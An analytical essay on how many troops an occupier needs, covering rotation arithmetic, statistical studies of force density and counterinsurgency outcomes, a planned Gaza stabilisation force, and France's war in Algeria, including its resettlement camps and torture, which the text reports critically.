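A hypothetical country has 6 million people, all of them in the area of operations. At 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, it needs 120,000. Local soldiers and police fit for duty supply 48,000, so the occupier must send 72,000. The occupier's units serve six-month tours with 18-month breaks, so a quarter of them are in the field at any time and the rotation requires 288,000 people. If four-fifths of the army's personnel are in deployable units, the whole army needs 360,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

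| Assumption | Foreign force | Share of units deployed | People in rotation | Whole army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72,000 | 1/4 | 288,000 | 360,000 |
| Twelve-month tours, same break | 72,000 | 2/5 | 180,000 | 225,000 |
| Half as many local forces | 96,000 | 1/4 | 384,000 | 480,000 |
| McGrath's 13.26 per 1,000 | 31,600 | 1/4 | 126,200 | 157,800 |

Replacing 20 per 1,000 residents with McGrath's figure cuts the required density by about a third but the occupying army by more than half, because the local forces stay the same size and make up a larger share of the smaller total. The choice between the two figures therefore matters more to the occupier's government than it first appears, and so does any error in estimating how many local police will turn up.

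Doubling the length of tours reduces the number of people needed by 135,000, but soldiers spend longer away at a time. Americans served tours of up to 12 or 13 months in Vietnam, and Quinlivan thought that Western governments were no longer willing to impose tours that long. He feared that frequent absences would drive experienced soldiers out of the army, which would then have to train replacements.

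A longer occupation requires more tours of duty even if the force stays the same size. Dobbins wrote in the same issue of *RAND Review* that none of his cases had ended successfully in less than seven years (quoted in Belton 2003). Over seven years, the occupier in the first row would send 14 successive contingents of 72,000, or about a million individual tours, and each soldier in rotation would go three or four times.

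### The stabilisation force for Gaza

The force now preparing to enter Gaza shows how far a real plan can differ from the rule. In November 2025 the United Nations Security Council authorised an International Stabilization Force under a ceasefire agreement between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that had governed the territory. Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026) lists the force's tasks, which include helping to secure the borders, protecting civilians and aid operations, and training Palestinian police.

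A year later the force was mainly a staff. Its American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, told reporters on 3 December 2026 that it could receive up to 500 troops within 60 days. According to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops for initial Gaza deployment*, up to 50 American staff officers and more than 15 from Kosovo, Morocco, Albania, Egypt and Jordan had prepared for the troops' arrival. Cornwell (2026) reported in *US general outlines Gaza peacekeeping deployment of 500 troops* that the United States commands the force but will not send its own troops into Gaza.

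More than two million people live in Gaza, so 500 troops are at most 0.25 per 1,000 residents. The rule of 20 per 1,000 would require at least 40,000 troops, and McGrath's average would require about 26,500. If the contributing countries supplied all 40,000 on six-month tours with 18-month breaks, they would need 160,000 troops in rotation. Even the density Quinlivan recorded in Cambodia, where the United Nations could not protect anybody by itself, would require 4,400.

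For a first contingent, the population of the district where it is based may be a better basis for the ratio than Gaza's whole population. Jeffers plans to base the contingent in Rafah, in the south, and 500 troops would reach 20 per 1,000 in a district of 25,000 people. But Arab News' *International force for Gaza says aims to deploy up to 500 troops in 'next 60 days'* reports that the Israeli army controls more than 60 per cent of the territory and that civilians are crowded into the rest. A force stationed where few people live could have a high ratio of troops to residents and still protect hardly anyone. For the same reason, a count that included Israeli soldiers would be a poor measure of how safe people are outside the area Israel controls.

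Jeffers said the troops would first have to secure themselves and the roads. The Israeli government has described the pilot's single mission as disarming Hamas, which is far more ambitious. The ratio gives good reason to doubt that 500 troops could disarm Hamas against resistance, although they might supervise a disarmament that Hamas had accepted. Xinhua attributes the delay to disputes over Hamas's weapons and Israel's withdrawal, which a larger force would not have settled, so the ratio does not explain it.

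### What a handful of chosen cases can show

The analysts behind these ratios chose their cases by outcome. McGrath studied only operations that he judged successful, and Kozelka did the same with Malaya and Iraq. Without failed operations for comparison, these cases cannot show whether successful forces had higher troop densities than unsuccessful ones, or how much an extra 10,000 troops would improve the odds.

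The densities also reflect how many troops governments had available. In Germany and Japan, the victorious armies were already there or nearby when the fighting ended. Planners for Austria feared serious resistance and estimated a need for 56.3 per 1,000, about five times what the Army deployed. The resistance never came. McGrath found that operations with more troops available tended to use more of them. An average of these densities therefore shows how many troops earlier governments used, which may be more or fewer than they needed.

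The rule relies most heavily on Malaya, but even there the effect of troop numbers is hard to isolate. Kozelka puts the British and Malayan forces at 4.4 per 1,000 in 1948, when they were losing ground, and at about 20 when they began to win. In between, the British also replaced their commander, switched from large jungle sweeps to small patrols, and cut the guerrillas off from the Chinese squatters who fed them. The guerrillas also had no significant help from abroad. Any of these factors could account for part of the change.

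A later RAND paper, *The Value and Limitations of Minimalist Stabilization Efforts*, describes large interventions as too few for broad generalisations, although they seem to offer better odds than small ones. Woodford also thinks samples as small as McGrath's cast doubt on the conclusions drawn from them, and the larger statistical studies he surveys give little support to a threshold at 20.

Where part of a population resisted, as in Malaya, Punjab and Northern Ireland, governments that wanted to stay in control used about 6 to 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, year after year. For a country of 25 million, that is 150,000 to 500,000 people, not counting those needed for rotation. A conqueror can run short of manpower even at the low end of that range, so the limit does not depend on 20 per 1,000 being the right ratio.

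## Statistical tests of whether troop numbers decide outcomes

Testing whether larger forces win more often requires a large sample that includes defeats, and no such sample existed when Quinlivan compared his 13 operations. Databases of wars listed hundreds of insurgencies but not the number of troops involved. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, the Iraq war prompted the US government to pay to collect the missing figures. The institute, which studies historical combat data, collected many of them and in 2008 began coding 102 conflicts since the Second World War into a database for the Center for Army Analysis (CAA), a research office of the US Army.

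Several research groups then tested whether manpower predicts success, some with this database and some with their own. They disagreed about whether force density matters and, if so, how much. Two groups published models simple enough to compare by hand.

### Friedman's 171 campaigns

Jeffrey Friedman published the largest of these studies, "Manpower and Counterinsurgency", in 2011. He started with a list of insurgencies that Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson had compiled for their work on mechanised armies. From about 400 further sources, he added the number of foreign and local troops, the number of insurgents, and the size and population of each area of operations. This gave him 171 campaigns since the First World War, of which the counterinsurgents won 62, or 36 per cent.

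Of the manpower measures Friedman compared, force density (the number of troops per inhabitant) predicted success most consistently. This supports Quinlivan's view that planners should consider the size of the population before the number of insurgents. The number of troops per insurgent was statistically related to the outcome only after Friedman controlled for other features of the wars. Neither the total number of troops nor the number per square kilometre had a statistical relationship with the outcome.

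He then looked for a minimum density by testing ten thresholds between 5 and 50 per 1,000. Forces above the threshold did not win significantly more often than forces below it at any of the ten. Fewer than 40 per cent of the forces that reached 20 per 1,000 won, hardly more than the 36 per cent for all campaigns.

Density can predict success even though no threshold does, if the chance of winning rises slowly and steadily instead of jumping at some point. Friedman's simplest model shows how slowly. It is a probit model, which adds up a score for each campaign and converts the score into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The only input is force density, written as troops per inhabitant, so 20 per 1,000 is 0.02:

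score = −0.548 + 3.102 × density.

At 20 per 1,000 the score is −0.548 + 0.062 = −0.486. About 31 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below −0.486, so the estimated chance of winning is 31 per cent. It rises to 34 per cent at 40 per 1,000 and 38 per cent at 80. An even chance corresponds to a score of zero, which is reached at 177 per 1,000, or more than one soldier or police officer for every six inhabitants. Few forces have ever come near that density, so the figure illustrates how slowly the estimated chance rises and is not a troop requirement.

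### The 41 campaigns of the Institute for Defense Analyses

Kneece and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, got a much steeper line from 41 conflicts in the CAA database, all large counterinsurgencies with usable troop figures. They counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents did not defeat the security forces militarily, even if the government later gave up for political reasons. They scored 18 campaigns as government wins, 14 as losses and nine as indecisive. The wins and indecisive campaigns together make 27 successes, or 66 per cent.

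Their model is logistic, a close relative of the probit. With density measured in troops per 1,000 inhabitants of the area of operations, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = −0.766 + 0.047 × density.

The chance of avoiding defeat reaches 50 per cent at about 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and 75 per cent at about 40. Each extra 10 troops per 1,000 multiplies the odds of avoiding defeat by about 1.6.

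| Security forces per 1,000 | Friedman: chance of winning | Kneece and colleagues: chance of not losing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 37% |
| 10 | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 31% | 54% |
| 40 | 34% | 75% |
| 80 | 38% | 95% |

If 10 million people live in the area of operations, going from 20 to 40 troops per 1,000 residents takes another 200,000 people. This raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points in Kneece and colleagues' model and by about two in Friedman's. A government might well send the troops if it believed the first estimate, but would probably spend the money on something else or stay at home if it believed the second.

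Kneece and colleagues also ran their model with four other variables alongside density. The p-value for density was 0.011, meaning that if density had no effect, a link at least this strong would appear in about one in 90 samples. When they counted only outright wins as successes, the p-value rose to 0.251, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

One other variable also passed the cut-off, with campaigns more likely to end in defeat when developed countries supplied much of the force. Kneece and colleagues suggested that local people may regard such troops as occupiers, and that Western governments tend to send combat troops only after other kinds of help have failed. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* likewise reports that armies need a higher density when fighting abroad than at home. Governments fight most counterinsurgencies in their own countries, but a conqueror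 fights abroad, so an average over all counterinsurgencies is probably too optimistic for a conqueror.

### What counts as success

Much of the gap between the two models arises because they predict different outcomes. Lyall and Wilson, whose list Friedman used, count a campaign as won only if the government destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without political concessions. Kneece and colleagues group stalemates and many negotiated endings with government wins, so their percentages would be higher than Friedman's even if troop density had no effect in either sample.

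They thought their results differed from those of earlier studies mainly because of scoring. To check, they compared how five research groups had scored 36 conflicts. All the groups agreed on 11, all but one agreed on another 12, and opinion was divided on the remaining 13. Their own finding depended on scoring five conflicts as indecisive when many other researchers called them defeats.

Research groups disagreed about how to score Portugal's wars in Angola and Mozambique. Portuguese forces held most of the territory in both colonies until the dictatorship in Lisbon fell in 1974 and the new government granted independence. Only Kneece and colleagues scored both wars as indecisive, because events in Lisbon had decided them. They also scored France's war in Algeria and Indonesia's occupation of East Timor as indecisive, while most groups scored them as defeats.

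Which scoring is more useful depends on the occupier's aim. An occupier that must eventually get the population to accept a settlement needs to know how often governments win. One that only wants to stay, and has no voters or allies who might lose patience with the occupation, has more reason to look at how often insurgents drove the troops out. Manpower plays a larger role under the second scoring, at least in the sample of Kneece and colleagues.

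### Which campaigns, and how many people lived there

Friedman's sample is four times as large as the 41 conflicts in Kneece and colleagues' study, and it reaches back to the First World War. Kneece and colleagues acknowledged that their sample may not be representative, since the CAA had chosen conflicts largely because information about them was available. They also dropped Morocco's war in Western Sahara, where so few people lived that troop density came to 655 per 1,000 inhabitants, and added the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956, which Lyall and Wilson had not listed as an insurgency. Both choices are defensible, but a few such choices can affect the results in a sample this small.

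The troop figures are uncertain too. For Peru, one table by Kneece and colleagues gives 550,000 security personnel, or 43 per 1,000 people in the area of operations. Another gives a density of 12 per 1,000, which implies about 150,000 personnel. For the American war in Vietnam, the two tables imply 1.6 million and 1.1 million personnel.

Kneece and colleagues found no significant link between troop density and outcome when they calculated density from national populations. Using the population of the area of operations instead therefore helps explain why they disagreed with earlier researchers, most of whom had used the whole country. It does not explain why they disagreed with Friedman, who also used the area of operations, although he may have drawn the boundaries differently.

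The figures in the appendix show that the strength of the link between troop density and outcome depends on which population is counted. Using national populations, 14 of the 41 forces had more than 20 members per 1,000 people, and 11 of those 14 avoided defeat (79 per cent), compared with 16 of the other 27 (59 per cent). Using only the population of the area of operations, 25 forces were above 20 per 1,000, and 21 of them avoided defeat (84 per cent), compared with six of the 16 below it (38 per cent). This change moved 11 campaigns above 20 per 1,000, and the government avoided defeat in all of them except the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

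National figures may hide how densely governments packed their troops into the districts that mattered. In Kenya, the British had about 10 troops per 1,000 people in the whole colony but 48 per 1,000 among the 1.5 million people in the affected area. But the size of the affected area can also depend on how the war went. A winning government confines the rebellion to a few districts, so the relevant population is small and the troop density is high, while a losing government faces rebellion everywhere. Kneece and colleagues used the whole national population for seven of the 14 defeats, but for only five of the other 27 campaigns. Some of those seven were small colonies such as Aden, where there was little to exclude, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it does reflect containment, success raised troop density as well as density contributing to success.

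The same appendix casts doubt on their advice that a force may need 40 to 50 per 1,000 to be confident of success.

| Security forces per 1,000 in the area of operations | Campaigns | Not lost | Won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 to 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 to 40 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 40 or more | 16 | 13 | 8 |

The report's main text gives different counts, with four successes in eight campaigns between 20 and 40 per 1,000 and 15 in 18 above that. In the appendix's figures, forces of 40 or more did no better than forces of 20 to 40. A logistic curve with a positive coefficient always rises, so it cannot show such a plateau. The clearest change comes somewhere between 15 and 20, but this is weak support for the old rule because it rests on a handful of campaigns and a generous definition of success, and Friedman found no such step in a sample four times the size.

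### Insurgents and violence

Other researchers found that the ratio of security forces to insurgents, called the tie-down ratio, predicted outcomes better than troop density. A Dupuy Institute team led by Christopher Lawrence analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found no correlation between density and outcome. Forces that outnumbered the insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won, while the insurgents usually won when there were two or fewer security personnel per insurgent.

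Lawrence's team also divided the conflicts by what motivated the insurgents. Where an insurgency had a narrow political or ideological base, the ratio made little difference. Where it was broadly popular, governments with an advantage of five to one or less lost every time. They lost half the time at ratios from six to one to ten to one, and won three-quarters of the time at higher ratios. Resistance from a population that hates its conqueror is likely to resemble the popular insurgencies, in which numbers mattered most.

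Andrew Hossack, an analyst at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, found a weaker effect in 34 conflicts. His model gives a 47 per cent chance of success at ten to one, the ratio at which Lawrence's team expected near-certain victory, and 77 per cent at a hundred to one. *COIN Manpower Ratio*, a statistical paper published by Small Wars Journal, rejects the ten-to-one rule as an undocumented assumption. At the CAA, Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser tested 34 variables on 74 conflicts and found that 11 correlated with the outcome, including the peak ratio. Density did not, so they left it out of their model.

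All these results depend on unreliable counts of insurgents. Kneece and colleagues found that in half the cases the CAA's figure and the British laboratory's differed by a factor of two. Reverse causation is a problem here too. When a government starts to lose, more people join the insurgents, which lowers the ratio of troops to insurgents.

Steven Goode's *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (2010) used year-by-year data from the CAA database to estimate how large a force it had taken to stop insurgent violence from rising and then reduce it. Goode used the intensity of the violence instead of the number of insurgents. Across 42 insurgencies, he found that the required force grows with the population and the intensity of the violence, and shrinks as local people make up a larger share of the force. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency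 III* (2016), a summary of the large studies, he claimed a statistically meaningful relationship between troop density and outcome.

Goode's minimum was 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, a seventh of the usual rule. It applies to a mild insurgency, and he set higher minimums for more violent ones. In a country of 10 million, the lowest figure comes to 28,000 soldiers. Many armies could supply that many, but an occupier can't know before it arrives how violent the resistance will be. The benefit of local forces is just as hard to count on, because the occupier has to recruit them from the people it has defeated.

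Goode's annual figures also showed a problem with studies that use each force's peak strength. Troop numbers often keep rising after a government has largely beaten an insurgency, so the peak can overstate the size of the force that beat it. In the data of Kneece and colleagues, troop numbers peaked in Colombia in 2006, 42 years after the war began, and in Greece in 1949, the year its civil war ended.

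### Why hard wars attract more troops

Governments usually send more troops when an insurgency is strong or a smaller force has already failed, and these are also the wars they are most likely to lose. Comparing large and small forces therefore partly compares hard wars with easy ones. This can hide the benefit of extra troops or even make them look harmful.

Suppose there are 200 campaigns, half against weak insurgencies and half against strong ones. A force of 10 troops per 1,000 inhabitants beats a weak insurgency 70 per cent of the time and a strong one 20 per cent of the time. A force of 40 per 1,000 wins 90 and 40 per cent of the time, which is 20 percentage points more in each case. Governments send the larger force against 80 of the 100 strong insurgencies but only 20 of the 100 weak ones.

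| Force sent | Weak insurgency | Strong insurgency | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 | 56 of 80 won | 4 of 20 won | 60 of 100 won |
| 40 per 1,000 | 18 of 20 won | 32 of 80 won | 50 of 100 won |

Quadrupling the force raises the chance of winning by 20 points, but a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that it lowers the chance by ten. Comparing insurgencies of similar strength would recover the true effect, but nobody has a good measure, taken before the troops arrived, of how hard a war was going to be. The intensity of violence is a partial substitute. But troops also change it, by deterring attacks or by giving the insurgents more targets, so controlling for it can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

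Friedman's nearly flat line is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit from extra troops. Goode's finding that violent insurgencies require larger forces makes this bias plausible, since Friedman's simplest model has no term for violence. But the bias can also run the other way, because governments may send large forces where they care most about the result, and then also spend more money, stay longer and accept more casualties. Wins that seem due to troop numbers would then be partly due to determination. Without knowing how governments chose force sizes, we cannot tell whether Friedman's estimate is too low, Kneece and colleagues' estimate is too high, or both.

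The data also include only the wars that governments chose to fight. A government that expects to need 500,000 troops and has 100,000 may never invade, or may leave early. Every sample therefore omits the cases in which manpower limited the conqueror most. A weak correlation between troop numbers and outcomes in these samples does not show that numbers would have been unimportant in the missing cases.

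### From estimates to armies

Kneece and colleagues based their main forecasts on a straight line fitted to 30 campaigns that had not ended in defeat, including Iraq, Bosnia and Kosovo, because they did not trust their logistic curve enough. For areas with more than 2.2 million people, the line gives a force of 22 per 1,000 inhabitants plus about 48,500. An area of 3 million people therefore needs 38 per 1,000, and one of 30 million needs 24. The line accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in force size. Because it leaves out the defeats, it has the same weakness as the averages of successful occupations. They acknowledged that it assumes each successful force was the right size.

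They applied the line to 54 countries, assuming that local people would make up three-fifths of the force. The United States had kept about 200,000 troops in Iraq and Afghanistan for six years, with considerable strain. Even if it could do so again, 11 of the 54 countries would be problematic for an American-led force. An occupier who could recruit nobody locally would need two and a half times as many foreign troops, so more countries would be problematic. Their methods produced estimates that varied by a factor of two or more, and they intended the results for long-range budgeting, not for planning an operation. Moore calls such formulas "plug-and-play" equations.

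In December 2009 Kneece and colleagues invited researchers from five organisations to a seminar to work out why their results conflicted. The participants recommended that future work use data from different parts of a single conflict instead of comparing whole wars. Within one war, the occupier, the insurgents and the politics at home stay roughly the same, while troop numbers vary by district and year. Commanders still send more troops to the worst districts, which biases the results, but researchers can at least see what happened before and after the troops arrived.

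## Case history: France in Algeria, 1954–1962

France increased its army in Algeria eightfold between 1954 and 1956, and kept at least that many troops there for most of the war, which ended in 1962. The war therefore allows a comparison between a thin force and a very dense one. The dense force broke up most of the rebel army, but France still withdrew from Algeria.

France invaded Algeria in 1830, and by 1954 it governed the north as a group of French departments. Algeria had 8.5 million Muslims and 984,000 others, most of them European settlers, in 1954, according to figures by the demographer Kamel Kateb reproduced by the French history teachers' association APHG. The Algerian Assembly, which France created in 1947, had 60 seats for people with French civil status and 60 for people with local status, so roughly a tenth of the population held half the seats.

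The French army in Algeria had an occupier's task, since it had to control people who had never agreed to French rule and might be helping the rebels. French rule was not a military occupation in the strict sense, though, because France claimed permanent sovereignty. The official term for the war until 1999 was "operations to maintain order", according to *Inventaire de la série H*, a guide to the French army's archives (Sarmant, Schillinger and Hardy, 2000).

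The rebels belonged to the National Liberation Front (FLN), which wanted independence and began the war with a series of attacks on 1 November 1954. Its armed wing was the National Liberation Army (ALN).

### From 5 troops per 1,000 to more than 40

France had about 50,000 troops in Algeria in 1954, trained and equipped for a war in Europe, according to *The French Army’s ability to adapt* by Noulens, a French colonel and historian. Noulens describes operations that used tanks, artillery and engineers to recover a few weapons and arrest a handful of suspects. The heavy units could do little more than hold the country's few roads, while guerrillas ambushed patrols and disappeared into the hills.

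France had sent 100,000 soldiers to Algeria by May 1955. That August the FLN organised killings of settlers around Constantine, and soldiers and settlers took revenge on local Muslims, regardless of any link to the FLN. According to the French army museum's *The French Army and the Armée de libération nationale (1954-1958)*, these massacres marked the real beginning of the war. In March 1956 the National Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give the government "special powers", which allowed the army to rely on conscripts and recalled reservists. By that summer France had 400,000 troops in Algeria, and the number later peaked at about 470,000.

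The Algerian auxiliaries, Muslims whom the French hired or armed for the war, are harder to count. *L'engagement des harkis (1954-1962)* (Hautreux 2006) gives army figures for four kinds of auxiliary that add up to about 14,000 in January 1957 and 27,000 that September. For the later peak, *L'histoire des Harkis*, a history based on the archives, gives 120,000 armed volunteers, while Noulens gives about 200,000 men by 1960. Part of the gap probably comes from the village self-defence groups. *Les supplétifs Algériens dans l'armée française pendant la guerre d'Algérie* (Ageron 1995) reports that some of their members had no weapon or shared one.

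The table uses the lower figure for auxiliaries, carries the 400,000 troops of 1956 forward to 1957, and divides by the 1954 population throughout.

| Date | French troops | Algerian auxiliaries | Troops per 1,000 | With auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1954 | 50,000 | very few | 5 | 5 |
| May 1955 | 100,000 | few | 11 | 11 |
| January 1957 | 400,000 | 14,000 | 42 | 44 |
| September 1957 | 400,000 | 27,000 | 42 | 45 |
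| 1960 | 470,000 | 120,000 | 50 | 62 |

The last row is somewhat too high because the population was growing. At 2.5 per cent a year, the population would have reached 11 million by 1960, and the density with auxiliaries would have been 54. The table also leaves out the European home guard, which had 66,500 members at the end of 1958. Most served one month a year, so only about 5,500 would have been on duty at once.

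*Counterinsurgency Force Ratios* gives a density of 63 per 1,000 inhabitants for 1956, but that figure includes 180,000 harkis, the best-known kind of auxiliary. The archives show only 2,186 harkis in January 1957. Even after this correction, the case counts against the planning rule of 20 per 1,000, because the French had more than twice that density from the summer of 1956 and still lost Algeria.

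### The grid of garrisons

Most of these troops never took part in a large battle. The French called their basic method *quadrillage*, after the squares of a grid. The army divided the country into sectors and scattered small posts across them, whose garrisons patrolled, checked travellers and kept watch on nearby villages. Hautreux explains that the posts were also meant to reassure the population. The system used so many men that even after the conscripts arrived, with 42 soldiers per 1,000 people, the army could not cover the countryside satisfactorily. Commanders also expected fewer conscripts from 1957, when the small age groups born around the Second World War began to reach military age.

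David Galula, a captain who led a company in the mountains of Kabylia from 1956, later became the best-known advocate of this kind of work. In his book *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964), he assumed that a small minority of any population actively supports the government, another small minority supports the rebels, and most people wait to see who will win. In his method, a large force first drives the guerrillas out of a district. A garrison then lives among the villagers, takes a census, controls movement, arrests the rebels' local committee and looks for residents willing to run and defend the village. Once they do, most of the soldiers can move on to the next district.

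The method therefore saves soldiers only if the villagers take over, and the French could not be sure that they would. Galula thought he had succeeded in his own sector, but the historian Grégor Mathias compared his account with army records and found the results more mixed.

The army also needed auxiliaries because auxiliaries knew the terrain and the language. The harkis were hired by the day, and Ageron reports that they earned 750 old francs for each day they served and paid for their own food. Their number rose from 17,000 in August 1958 to about 60,000 at the end of 1960. Les Chemins de la Mémoire's *La guerre d’Algérie des harkis* (2013) lists the motives that historians have proposed for joining: loyalty to France or to order, pressure from the army, the pay, and anger at FLN violence. A man who joined because of pressure or poverty might leave if his circumstances improved, so the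 total is weak evidence of how many Algerians supported French rule.

The French did not fully trust these men. According to Ageron, the army's precautions included locking or chaining up the weapons, posting Europeans among the guards and planting informers in the units. The harkis complained that after operations the soldiers disarmed them, left them unprotected in the village and locked themselves in their own post. Some of the distrust was justified. In 1957 France armed a force of 1,400 men under a former nationalist named Belhadj, who was supposed to fight the ALN while pretending to belong to it. His men killed him in April 1958 and nearly all joined the ALN.

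In 1957, officials proposed giving the auxiliaries Algerian ranks and a structure of their own, which could have reduced France's need for French soldiers. General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief, refused because he thought this would lay the foundations of an Algerian army and so of an Algerian nation. An independent force could also have turned against France.

### Barriers and mobile forces

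Fighters and weapons also came in from Tunisia and Morocco, which had become independent in 1956. The army could not spare the men to guard the frontiers closely, so it built barriers. The Morice Line, which began operating in September 1957, ran for 280 kilometres near the Tunisian border. Its core was a fence 2.5 metres high, and an electronic system showed at once where someone had cut or lifted it. Troops patrolled beside it, and reinforcements came from further back when the alarm sounded. Noulens stresses that the line was a filter that detected people and was never meant to be impassable.

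Without the barrier, posting one sentry every 20 metres would have taken 14,000 people at any moment, or 56,000 in total if each position needs four people to staff it around the clock. Those sentries would still have been too thinly spread to stop a large group. In the first five months of 1958, ALN units from Tunisia tried to force their way through the barrier and lost about 2,400 dead, while the French lost 279. After that, the forces inside Algeria received little help from outside, but an ALN army remained in Tunisia, where the French could not destroy it without widening the war.

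General Maurice Challe took command in December 1958 and concentrated the army's mobile troops on one region at a time, instead of sending them after each report of guerrillas. They broke the ALN's companies into small bands. Light tracking units of French soldiers and harkis then followed these bands for weeks, while the sector garrisons occupied the ground and recruited local men to stop the guerrillas coming back. Helicopters put troops on mountain ridges without a long climb. Noulens judges that the results were satisfactory by early 1960, when many ALN fighters had gone over to the French.

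The core of Challe's striking force was only about 15,000 professional soldiers, roughly 3 per cent of the French troops in Algeria. The rest were still needed to guard the roads, farms and towns while the striking force attacked, and to hold each region after it moved on.

### Moving the population and administering it

The army also moved people to make them easier to guard. It declared large areas forbidden, removed the inhabitants and treated anyone who remained as an enemy, so soldiers there no longer had to tell guerrillas from farmers. By late 1960, over 2.1 million displaced civilians, nearly a quarter of the population, lived in more than 1,150 "regroupment" camps.

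If these 2.1 million people had lived in hamlets of 100, a ratio of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants would have required 42,000 soldiers. That would have put two in each hamlet, too few to keep one sentry awake all night. The 1,150 camps held about 1,800 people each, so the same force would have provided about 36 soldiers per camp. Resettlement made the same ratio of soldiers to inhabitants far more useful, and it also cut the guerrillas off from food and information.

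The inhabitants lost their fields and animals, and many of the camps had too little food and medical care. Michel Rocard, a young official who later became prime minister, reported on the hunger there in 1959, and the press obtained his report. The French government never published a death toll. The historian Fabien Sacriste estimates that almost 200,000 people died in the camps, a third of them babies under one year old. The camps may have made the population easier to watch, but they also gave the people uprooted by the army a new reason to hate it, which may have made it more difficult to gain their support.

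Controlling the countryside also required officials, and France had few there. The rural districts, known as mixed communes, often covered more ground than a French *arrondissement*, a subdivision of a department. An official report of 1956, which Sarmant and colleagues quote, called Algeria "dangerously under-administered" and blamed this for much of the rebellion's success. From 1955 the government sent army officers to run Specialised Administrative Sections (SAS), which provided schools, medical care and help with paperwork, and also collected information.

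By the end of 1960, according to Ageron, there were 697 sections, including the urban ones, with nearly 20,000 Algerian guards. That is about one section for every 13,600 inhabitants and fewer than 30 guards per section, and the guards' main job was to protect the section itself. France had ruled Algeria for more than a century, but its administration began to reach many Algerians only during the war.

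### The Battle of Algiers

In January 1957 the government gave General Jacques Massu civil and military powers in Algiers, where FLN bombs were killing civilians. Estimates of the size of his 10th Parachute Division range from 4,600 men in Noulens's account to 10,000 in *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*. Even 10,000 men was a small force for a city of several hundred thousand people.

At the end of January the FLN called an eight-day general strike. Soldiers tore open shop shutters and took workers to their jobs in lorries, and the strike soon collapsed. Sharp had warned that a ruler can deal with people who refuse individually. The FLN had organised a collective refusal in Algiers, but the soldiers still confronted shopkeepers one at a time.

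Colonel Roger Trinquier, who served under Massu, organised the surveillance. His staff took a census, numbered each district, block and house, and required selected residents to report who lived in their building and who had moved. Soldiers then had grounds to arrest anyone they found at the wrong address. The system made residents do much of the watching, which a few thousand soldiers could not have done themselves.

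The paratroopers tortured many of the people they arrested, using methods including electric shocks and near-drowning. They wanted names before the other members of a cell learned of the arrest and moved. Trinquier defended this in *Modern Warfare* (1961), arguing that a terrorist who exposes civilians to danger must accept interrogation as a soldier accepts the risk of wounds, and that specialists must force the secret from him if he refuses to talk. The argument applies only if the interrogators already know that the prisoner is a terrorist, but much of the interrogation in Algiers served to find out who was.

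By October 1957 the French had captured or killed the leaders of the network, and the bombing had stopped. Besides torture, the paratroopers had used police files, the census, checkpoints, curfews and captured FLN members who had changed sides, and nobody can separate the contribution of torture from that of the other methods. Defenders of torture have still treated the outcome as proof that it worked. Massu himself said in 2000 that the army could have done without torture.

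France's use of torture became a political liability. Paul Teitgen, the senior official in charge of the police in Algiers, resigned in 1957. He later counted 3,024 people who had disappeared after their arrest, a figure that the army's supporters have disputed. Henri Alleg, a communist newspaper editor whom the paratroopers had tortured, described his treatment in *La Question* (1958), which sold widely before the government seized it. According to *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*, torture also reduced support for France abroad.

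### What the war cost

Nearly 2 million soldiers crossed the Mediterranean between 1955 and 1962, according to the general history *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie 1954-1962*, including most of the men born between 1932 and 1943 who were liable for service. The inscription on the national memorial, reproduced in alger-roi.fr's *memorial national*, gives 1,343,000 conscripts and recalled reservists and 405,000 regulars, but these figures also include those who served in Morocco and Tunisia.

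Conscription let France avoid much of the rotation that Quinlivan described. Most conscripts served in Algeria once and went home when the next age group replaced them, so the army did not need several units at home for each one in the field. But conscription also brought the war to nearly every French family with a son of the right age. Keeping 400,000 troops there from the summer of 1956 to the ceasefire in March 1962 took about 2.3 million years of service.

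The cost of paying the harkis rose as the army recruited more of them. Ageron reports a budget of 8,665 million old francs for them at the start of 1959, enough to pay about 31,700 men for a year at 750 francs a day. That was close to the 30,000 men the government had authorised the previous summer. Challe then won approval for another 30,000, and the army far exceeded the budget. In 1960 it had to raise the basic wage by a tenth because it could not find enough recruits. These sums were small beside the cost of the regular army and of the development plan for Algeria that General Charles de Gaulle announced in October 1958.

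Between 23,000 and 25,000 French soldiers died, some in accidents. The number of Algerian dead is still in dispute. The Algerian state gives 1.5 million, while French historians who compared censuses from before and after the war estimated roughly 250,000 to 300,000. Estimates for ALN fighters alone run from about 140,000 to 153,000, including perhaps 12,000 whom their own side killed in purges.

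The number of auxiliaries whom Algerians killed in revenge after the ceasefire is just as contested. *L'histoire des Harkis* gives 60,000 to 80,000, while other estimates start at about 10,000. *L'histoire des Harkis* also reports that France took in only about 15,000 auxiliaries, or 90,000 people including their families.

### Why France left

The ALN inside Algeria was far weaker in 1960 than in 1957, but France agreed to independence in 1962. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios* argues that no number of troops could have made up for the lack of an achievable political aim. France wanted to keep Algeria French without treating most Algerians as equals. An 1865 measure let Muslim men apply for citizenship only if they gave up their customs and traditions, and only 1,309 out of four million did so at the time. The FLN offered independence. It eliminated rival nationalists and built a shadow administration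 in the villages that collected money and settled disputes.

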